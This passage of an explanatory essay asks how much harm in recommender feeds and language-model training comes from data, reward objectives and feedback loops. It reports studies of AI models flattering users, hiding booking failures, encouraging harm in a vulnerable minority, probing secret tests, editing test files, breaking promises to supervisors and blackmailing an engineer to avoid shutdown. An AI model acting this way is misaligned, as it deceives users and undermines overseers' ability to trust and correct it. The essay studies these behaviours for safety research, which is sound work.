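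The experiment also can't show how much of the shift comes from X's objective. The algorithmic feed favored popular posts, with an average of 13,212 likes per post compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. It also showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts might have done well because they got more engagement, or because of some other choice by the company. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

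### Moving hostile posts up and down

Experiments that compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one change thousands of posts for many reasons at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed only one kind of post. It used a language model to check each political post on X for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the feed.

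The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used X through a browser extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept X's own ranking.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
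|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the opposing party, the day after | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects were symmetrical although the changes in exposure were not, so the effects may not be proportional to the number of hostile posts. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the increase in warmth. But most participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

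This is good evidence that a ranking rule can affect how people feel about the other party. It is less certain that an engagement objective causes that harm. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. They also found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X when they moved the hostile posts. Milli and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by showing that Twitter's engagement ranking did select more hostile tweets. But the ranking changed exposure by far less than 91%, which may be why Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarization when they switched the whole algorithm on.

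A much larger experiment gives some idea of whether such effects last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The first moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. The second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. The third added news from 95 credible sources. The fourth replaced some political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, and the fifth replaced some with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

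Across the 9,386 participants, the new rankings reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the opposing one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler toward their own. Of the individual rankings, only the one that moved outrage down and the one that added news had significant effects.

With less polarizing ranking, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X was trying to maximize time spent, it hadn't fully succeeded. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences, particularly with the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. As with Milli and colleagues' stated-preference feed, what people liked differed from what reduced hostility.

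### The case for user demand

Studies of YouTube provide the best evidence that people's own choices matter more than the recommender. Milli and colleagues note that these studies found people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. The studies came after critics accused YouTube of leading viewers toward extreme videos.

A viewing history alone can't settle the matter, because it mixes what YouTube recommended with what the person wanted. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found a way to separate them. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many people who watched far-right videos. For each history, they ran four automated accounts:

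1. All four accounts watched the same 60 videos from the person's history, so YouTube had the same data about each of them.
2. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched.
3. The other three chose 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

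On average, the three accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist videos and largest for those who watched the most far-right videos. Results were similar for people who watched far-left videos. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and within about 30 videos their sidebar recommendations looked like those of a moderate viewer. A few far-right videos still appeared on the homepage after 90 videos.

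If a far-right viewer would have watched milder videos by letting YouTube choose, then the viewer's own preferences explain why they watched more extreme ones. That would be hard to reconcile with a recommender that steadily leads everyone to more extreme videos.

But the experiment takes those preferences as given. The viewers had used YouTube before the researchers' data began, and earlier recommendations may have helped form their tastes or led them to the channels they watched, as X's algorithm led people to accounts they then followed. The experiment also compares the recommender with a viewer's own choices rather than with another recommender. YouTube could show a far-right viewer milder videos than the viewer would choose, but more extreme ones than it would show with a different objective.

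YouTube's changes to its algorithm in 2019 suggest that the ranking matters too. The company claimed that they cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. If that is roughly right, much of the earlier viewing depended on the ranking as well as demand. Hosseinmardi and colleagues collected their data after the changes, and they say their findings apply only to the period since then.

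### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured and when. Ranking has large, consistent effects on what people see, smaller effects on how they feel while reading it, and still smaller effects on settled attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues saw this within one experiment, in which changes in anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey at the end. X's algorithm changed people's opinions on current issues but not their party loyalty, and the University of St.Gallen suggests this may be because such opinions shift more easily.

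The short length of the experiments is a bigger problem. Stray and colleagues estimate that American affective polarization has risen over the long term by about 0.6 degrees a year, or 0.08 degrees over seven weeks. Piccardi and colleagues' estimates were uncertain by about 2 degrees either way, so a seven-week experiment with similar precision couldn't detect that rise even if feed ranking caused all of it. Reranking can produce a visible effect in a week only because it makes a large, abrupt change to the feed.

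Years of recommendations had influenced whom people followed, so a chronological feed in 2020 or 2023 differed from what they would have seen if ranking had never existed. Milli and colleagues list this among the limits of their study. Comparisons with a chronological feed could therefore understate ranking's long-run effects. They could also overstate them if people get used to angry posts and stop reacting to them.

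These experiments also changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of each platform's users. Participants' friends kept their usual feeds and posted as before, as did politicians and publishers, who had no reason to write differently for so few readers. They would have a reason if a whole platform adopted a new ranking, and Stray and colleagues expect the effect on polarization to be larger then. Similarly, the chronological feeds still contained posts that people had written to do well under the algorithm. An experiment that randomizes users can't measure how a ranking changes what people post, because everyone in it sees posts from the same creators.

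### Facebook's 2018 change and the people who write posts

The best-known evidence that creators adapt comes from internal Facebook documents rather than an experiment. Facebook changed its ranking for everyone, so there was no comparable unchanged platform to measure against.

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing, which he presented as better for users' well-being. According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had been declining.

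Facebook measured success by assigning points to interactions. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the system rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had counted as significant, together they would have been worth 480,000 likes before multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

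Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80%. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported from the same set of documents that Polish parties described the result as a "social civil war" online.

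People who posted worked out that the ranking promoted angry posts and wrote more of them, so even users who ignored every angry post had more to scroll past. As with the ad auctions, this kind of harm doesn't depend on errors in the data.

Still, these accounts come from people with something to gain from blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own negative messaging. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behavior. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Outside researchers found that Republican groups gained engagement after the change, but wrote that "without the actual algorithm we cannot say what caused the change", according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican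 groups, researchers say*.

Facebook ran tests on its actual algorithm. Its data scientists focused on a part of the formula that boosted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When the team proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea. But according to an employee's memo about the meeting, he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interactions Facebook was trying to maximize.

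## Training experiments on language models

Anyone can download an open language model and train copies of it toward different rewards, which outsiders can't do with Facebook's ranking system. If the copies then behave differently, the reward is a likely cause. AI companies can run the same experiment on their own models, and some publish the results.

A chatbot's training has several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The objective in the first two stages is to imitate the data, so a bad habit learned there probably comes from the text. In the third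 stage, the model learns from its own answers, and the reward determines which of them it repeats.

### From ratings to rewards

Some rewards come from a program, such as one that runs tests on the model's code. For qualities that a program can't check, companies use a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to give each answer a score, usually so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

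In reward hacking, a language model raises its reward in ways its designers didn't want, for example by rewriting the tests its code is supposed to pass. Models can also learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Sycophancy is harder to classify because the people who rated the answers may have liked it.

Suppose raters prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one 60% of the time. The formula then scores the agreeable answer 0.405 points higher. A model trained only to maximize its score would end up giving the agreeable answer every time. To prevent such extremes, developers often subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model gave each answer half the time, the trained model does best under the penalty by giving the agreeable answer with odds of e^(0.405/β) to 1, where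 β is the weight of the penalty.

| Penalty weight β | How often the trained model gives the agreeable answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Every row uses the same ratings, reward model and starting model. The raters mildly preferred agreement, and depending on the objective, the trained model can keep that mild preference or agree almost every time. The data are also a cause, because if the raters had been evenly split, the model would have stayed at 50% at any weight.

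Real ratings seem to favor answers that agree with the rater. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs and that people may give better ratings to answers that support their own biases. Sharma and colleagues also found some evidence that training on human ratings contributes to sycophancy. It is still unclear how much sycophancy comes from that training and how much was already in the pretraining text.

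### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

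According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

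This could happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the reward and the thumbs signal 20%, the candid answer scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points higher overall. If the split is 60% to 40%, it scores 0.2 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

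OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

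The trial with users was unlikely to catch this problem because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the update had trained the model to improve. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will score well on these measures. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when its metrics are good.

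OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from the company responsible, which called its findings an early assessment and gave no measurements. OpenAI also changed several things at once. To show how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mattered, it would have had to retrain the model without that reward and keep everything else the same.

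### Rewarding users' approval

Williams and colleagues had run a more extreme version of this experiment the year before. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, and generated conversations between it and simulated users who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback, generated more conversations with the new version, and repeated this until user approval stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts.

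| Situation | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage the habit |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
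| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the conversations about trying something harmful. It learned the harmful behaviors within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned them too.

A model predictably learns to encourage drug use if every user rewards it for that. A more interesting test used two kinds of therapy users. Most approved of good advice, but a minority approved when the model encouraged their harmful behavior. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to do this even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were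 gullible.

A model that can tell its users apart can encourage drug use among the 2% who reward it and give the other 98% the responses they reward. If it had to treat everyone alike, encouraging drug use would lose it far more approval than it gained. Improving the feedback from the 98% therefore does not protect the 2%.

The same ability makes the harm harder to detect in tests. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of its users, an evaluator who samples 100 typical conversations should expect about two bad ones, and a test whose prompts don't describe the user may reveal none. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

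Williams and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm by changing the training data. Mixing in examples from public safety datasets, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the public tests. Using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find and remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped making false claims about failed bookings and became better at steering users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. The objective still rewarded approval, so the model could still learn other ways to get it when the filter removed one.

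These users were simulations, mostly played by Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, and the researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions so that harmful answers would win approval. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup for advice about smoking and similar choices is unrealistic. The experiment shows what a model will learn if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many people do. Its conversations also lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was too unstable to increase the harm much further, so the experiment doesn't test whether a chatbot would learn to change its users over time, as some simulated recommenders did.

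### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used milder rewards, the kind a business might choose. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the winners. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version.

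Nobody in the simulated audience asked for lies, and the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o checked the messages the models wrote about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories. The table shows the share it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
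| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates went up. In one pitch for a watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material, while the trained model praised the case's soft, flexible silicone, though the product description contained nothing about silicone. Invented details like this make a pitch more vivid, and the buyers had no way to check them.

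The paper's headline figures make these changes sound larger, because they are relative. It reports that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. A 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. Some of the headline pairs also mix models. A 4.9% gain in votes appears next to a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the votes are Llama's and the disinformation is Qwen's. (Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2%, so the mix-up doesn't exaggerate the problem.)

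Llama was the exception. Its posts became more popular with the simulated users while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Llama had started with far more disinformation than Qwen, and the simulated users may have disliked it. So rewarding engagement doesn't always increase disinformation. The effect depends on what the audience likes and on what the model was already writing.

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, who chose the trained Llama's version over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to readers, but this test doesn't show whether the misleading pitches were the most persuasive.

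### From cheating on a task to pleasing the grader

Models have also found ways to cheat on programming tasks, where the reward seems more reliable because the code either passes its tests or fails. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. Its rate of detected cheating was the highest METR had recorded for any public model in that test setup.

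Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They also discuss a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that learned reward hacking can spread to wider misbehavior. One proposed explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly. Developers can partly prevent the spread by telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that the rewarded behavior matches the instructions. If this explanation is right, the same reward for the same hack can have different effects depending on the training prompt.

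Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, wanted to measure this goal directly. A model that does what its developers want and a model that only wants a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers separated the two in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and training manuals, saying that the grader prefers one style of code and that someone else, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
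2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the styles they used.

If the style follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, the model is favoring the grader's preference over the user's. The documents need to describe graders and users as preferring different styles, because a model trained only on descriptions of what graders like might reasonably infer that users like it too.

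They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether its opponent was users, the company's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed much less from checkpoint to checkpoint. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents.

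A second test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, although using the tool was the way to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, but its honesty depended much more on what the grader rewarded. Even without any documents, it broke its promise at close to the 87% rate in the table.

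The same method also worked on models that had learned to cheat during training. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained two open models on coding tasks that rewarded them for passing tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. The method made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b far more responsive to the grader, increasing the difference in coding style between its two copies from 33 percentage points to 86. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the difference grew only from 2 points to 15.

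All of the o3 results come from a single run, and for two of the four main sets of coding tasks the increase was small or uncertain. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have differed in some important way, or the fake documents may simply not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs many times and warn that a negative result could have this cause. It is too early to say that reinforcement learning generally makes models side with their graders.

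### Why a trait spreads during training

Several recent papers borrow mathematics from evolutionary biology to explain why a trait becomes more common during training. Many of the experiments use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

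Suppose two out of ten answers flatter the user and get 8 points, while the others get 7. The average is 7.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each flattering answer has an advantage of (8 − 7.2) / 0.4 = 2, and each of the others has −0.5. The advantages would be the same if the flattering answers had scored 7.01, because the size of the lead doesn't matter when nothing else affects the score. Real answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and length, so a tiny bonus for flattery would usually have little effect on the advantages.

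*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an approximate formula for how fast a behavior spreads:

gain per batch = learning constant × share of answers that show the behavior × their average advantage

With the same average advantage, a behavior found in 20% of answers will therefore gain 20 times as much as one found in 1%. A behavior that never occurs gains nothing, even if the reward would strongly favor it. The starting share comes from earlier training, mostly on data, and the advantage comes from the reward. Because the formula multiplies them, the behavior can't be attributed to either one alone, much as a rectangle's area can't be attributed to its width or height alone. The report tested such predictions on 318 training runs. Behaviors present before reinforcement learning helped predict those present afterward, but their frequency could change dramatically during training.

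*Select and Improve* (2026) likewise finds that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems often selects among strategies already present in the model's pretraining data, and can train the model to use different ones for different problems. This fits the results for Llama and Qwen, which responded differently to the same audience because they started with different tendencies.

A trait can even spread when the reward doesn't favor it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a very simple simulated model with a fixed reward that depended only on the quality of its actions, and varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. Traits became more common when they correlated with quality and less common when they correlated with poor quality. If a model's most accurate answers are also its most flattering ones, then a reward for accuracy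 alone will increase flattery. The objective would not be flawed in the ordinary sense, and the remedy would be to give the model examples of answers that are accurate without being flattering.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one possible pressure, the variety of training tasks. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes a model more likely to start reasoning about what will earn a reward.

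If a model is trained on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is rewarded 1% of the time, but the habit of looking for what the grader rewards can succeed on all 100. The habit can therefore take over even if it starts out much rarer than the tricks. In the toy model, it took over even when it was made rarer, as long as the training became varied enough. This could explain the trend that Højmark and colleagues found in o3, though nobody has shown that it does.

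### Changing the examples instead

Training on bad examples can produce broad misbehavior without any reward for it. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on safe code has the same objective of imitating the examples, so the misbehavior probably comes from the examples themselves. However, developers rarely train a model on only flawed code, and the effect may be weaker when such examples are a small part of a broad mix.

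Good examples can have broad effects too. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how the company reduced this. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

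| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing, and explaining the ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows are the most informative. Every example in both sets showed a model refusing to do wrong in much the same kind of situation, and the training objective was the same. The only important difference was the quality of the reasons given, and the set with better reasons worked much better. In the final set, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

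Training on situations that resemble the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehavior in separate automated audits, so the company would have had less warning of a problem that was still there. The training in the last row avoids this because it uses advice to users, which looks very different from a test in which the model itself faces the temptation. The copy trained on this advice did best in the audits.

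In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories were about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training for good behavior might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or the model might never have learned how to behave in such situations and have fallen back on its pretraining, which included a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. They chose the third, partly because misbehavior declined during reinforcement learning even in a model without the new documents. This is good evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second, because that run used only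 tasks designed to make the model harmless, not the coding and other tasks that might have encouraged blackmail.

Anthropic had good reason to suspect its rewards, but it ended up changing mostly its training examples. Kutasov and colleagues don't think this would stop a model from learning to cheat on training tasks that reward cheating.

### Which comparisons isolate the objective

Few of these experiments train two copies of a model that differ only in their reward. Rosu and Wang (2026) come close in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Claude model to question other models and uncover bad behavior that the researchers had planted in them. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to game the score by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations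 of the same model and reward the better one, which was harder to game. The data also mattered, since the auditor made too many false accusations unless some of the models it questioned had no planted behavior.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, kept the data fixed more strictly. In 60 training runs, the same small model saw the same prompts in the same order and scored its own answers from 0 to 9. One run produced a model that professed love for the universe, another a political loyalist, and another a model that declared its own answers worth "a full Band 10/10". The prompts can't explain these differences. But the model, not the researcher, set the rewards, so chance differences early in a run may have reinforced themselves. Zhong also describes the work as mostly a toy project.

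| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before and after its update (OpenAI) | Not fully disclosed | Rewards, memory and data |
| Few or many vulnerable users (Williams and colleagues) | Starting model and the goal of winning approval | Who gave the feedback |
| Models before and after competing for an audience (El and Zou) | Products, candidates and news topics | Whether the model had any further training |
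| Early and late o3 checkpoints (Højmark and colleagues) | Training run | Amount of training |
| Individual scores or paired comparisons (Rosu and Wang) | Type of model and planted behaviors | Reward |
| Plain or well-reasoned refusals (Kutasov and colleagues) | Starting model and the goal of imitation | Examples |

Comparing a model before and after training can show that the training caused the harm, which an audit of a finished product can't. But it can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data, because the training introduced both. Thumbs-up clicks, like clicks on a post, are both data and a source of reward. OpenAI also changed both when it wrote realistic conversations to test honesty, fairness and openness to correction, and used them in reinforcement learning. It found evidence that training on such traits can make models safer more broadly, but the results don't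 show whether the conversations or the reward made the difference.

Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between the objective and the training data, because the model writes the answers and then learns from the ones selected using the reward. El and Zou's method is a clear example, since it trains the model by ordinary imitation of whichever message the audience liked. They could isolate the effect of the objective by training another copy on the same pairs of messages to imitate the more accurate message in each pair.

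## Methods for dividing responsibility among data, objective and loop

An experiment that changed the data, the objective and the loop separately might still not show what share of a harm the data caused. Shares are easy to work out when each part adds a fixed amount of harm regardless of the others. But the parts of a learning system often strengthen each other's effects, and then there can be more than one correct way to divide the harm among them.

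### Eight versions of one system

Suppose a platform shows a job ad to 45% of eligible men and 15% of eligible women, a gap of 30 percentage points. Its engineers build a reference version of each part: click records from ads shown at random, an objective that doesn't favor the likeliest clickers, and a model that doesn't retrain on responses to its own choices. Each part can be either as deployed or replaced by its reference version, which makes eight possible systems. The engineers run all eight and measure the gap. (The numbers are invented.)

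| Parts left as deployed | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Data | 4 |
| Objective | 6 |
| Loop | 0 |
| Data and objective | 16 |
| Data and loop | 6 |
| Objective and loop | 10 |
| All three | 30 |

One engineer starts with the deployed system and repairs each part separately. Repairing the data cuts the gap from 30 to 10, so the data seem responsible for 20 points. By the same test, the objective is responsible for 24 points and the loop for 14. These add up to 58, almost twice the gap.

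Another engineer starts with the all-reference system and swaps in one deployed part at a time. The data then account for 4 points, the objective for 6 and the loop for none, for a total of 10. Neither engineer has made a mistake, because the first measured how much each repair would help now and the second measured how much harm each part does by itself.

The totals differ because most of the gap comes from combinations. The data and the objective together produce 16 points, 6 more than the sum of what each produces alone. The data and the loop together produce 2 extra points, and the objective and the loop produce 4. The remaining 8 points appear only when all three parts are as deployed. So 10 points come from single parts, 12 from pairs and 8 from the full combination. The first engineer counted the pairs' points twice and the last 8 points three times, and the second engineer didn't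 count any of them.

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a compromise for dividing what a group of players earns together. To apply it here, one adds the deployed parts in every possible order, records how much the gap grows when each part is added, and averages each part's results across all the orders.

| Order of arrival | Data | Objective | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, objective, loop | 4 | 12 | 14 |
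| Data, loop, objective | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| Objective, data, loop | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Objective, loop, data | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Loop, data, objective | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| Loop, objective, data | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | 64 | 82 | 34 |
| **Average (total ÷ 6)** | 10.7 | 13.7 | 5.7 |

In the top row, for example, the data raise the gap from 0 to 4, the objective raises it to 16, and the loop raises it to 30. The averages add up to 30, apart from rounding. The loop gets 5.7 points although it does nothing alone, because the method gives it half of the extra points from each pair it belongs to and a third of the 8 points that appear only when all three are present.

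Dividing the extra points equally is a convention. The eight measurements don't show that the data and the objective are each responsible for half of the 6 points they produce together. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, use rules of this kind to divide unfairness among a model's inputs, such as age and marital status. They note that Shapley's rule belongs to a family of rules in which the shares add up to the total and interchangeable parts get equal shares. Another rule in the family gives each part the harm it does alone and divides the rest equally, which here gives 10.7 points to the data, 12.7 to the objective and 6.7 to the loop. Shapley's rule has the advantage of giving nothing to a part that never makes a difference.

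Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that have several causes. According to *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, the fractions of a disease attributed to different exposures can add up to more than 100%. If a disease struck only people with both of two exposures, removing either one would prevent every case. One response is to calculate sequential fractions, which *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* defines as the extra share of disease that removing one risk factor prevents after others are gone. Sequential fractions make sense for a health agency that knows which risk it will tackle first, and would make sense for a platform that has decided the order of its repairs.

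The removal test can also understate a cause. Suppose two people throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one throw is removed, so the test identifies neither throw as a cause. Similarly, a platform's data and objective might each be enough to keep women from seeing an ad. Engineers who repaired each one while leaving the other unchanged would see no improvement and might conclude that neither was responsible. Changing one part while holding the others fixed can therefore show that the part was a cause, but can't rule it out.

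### Interactions in trained models

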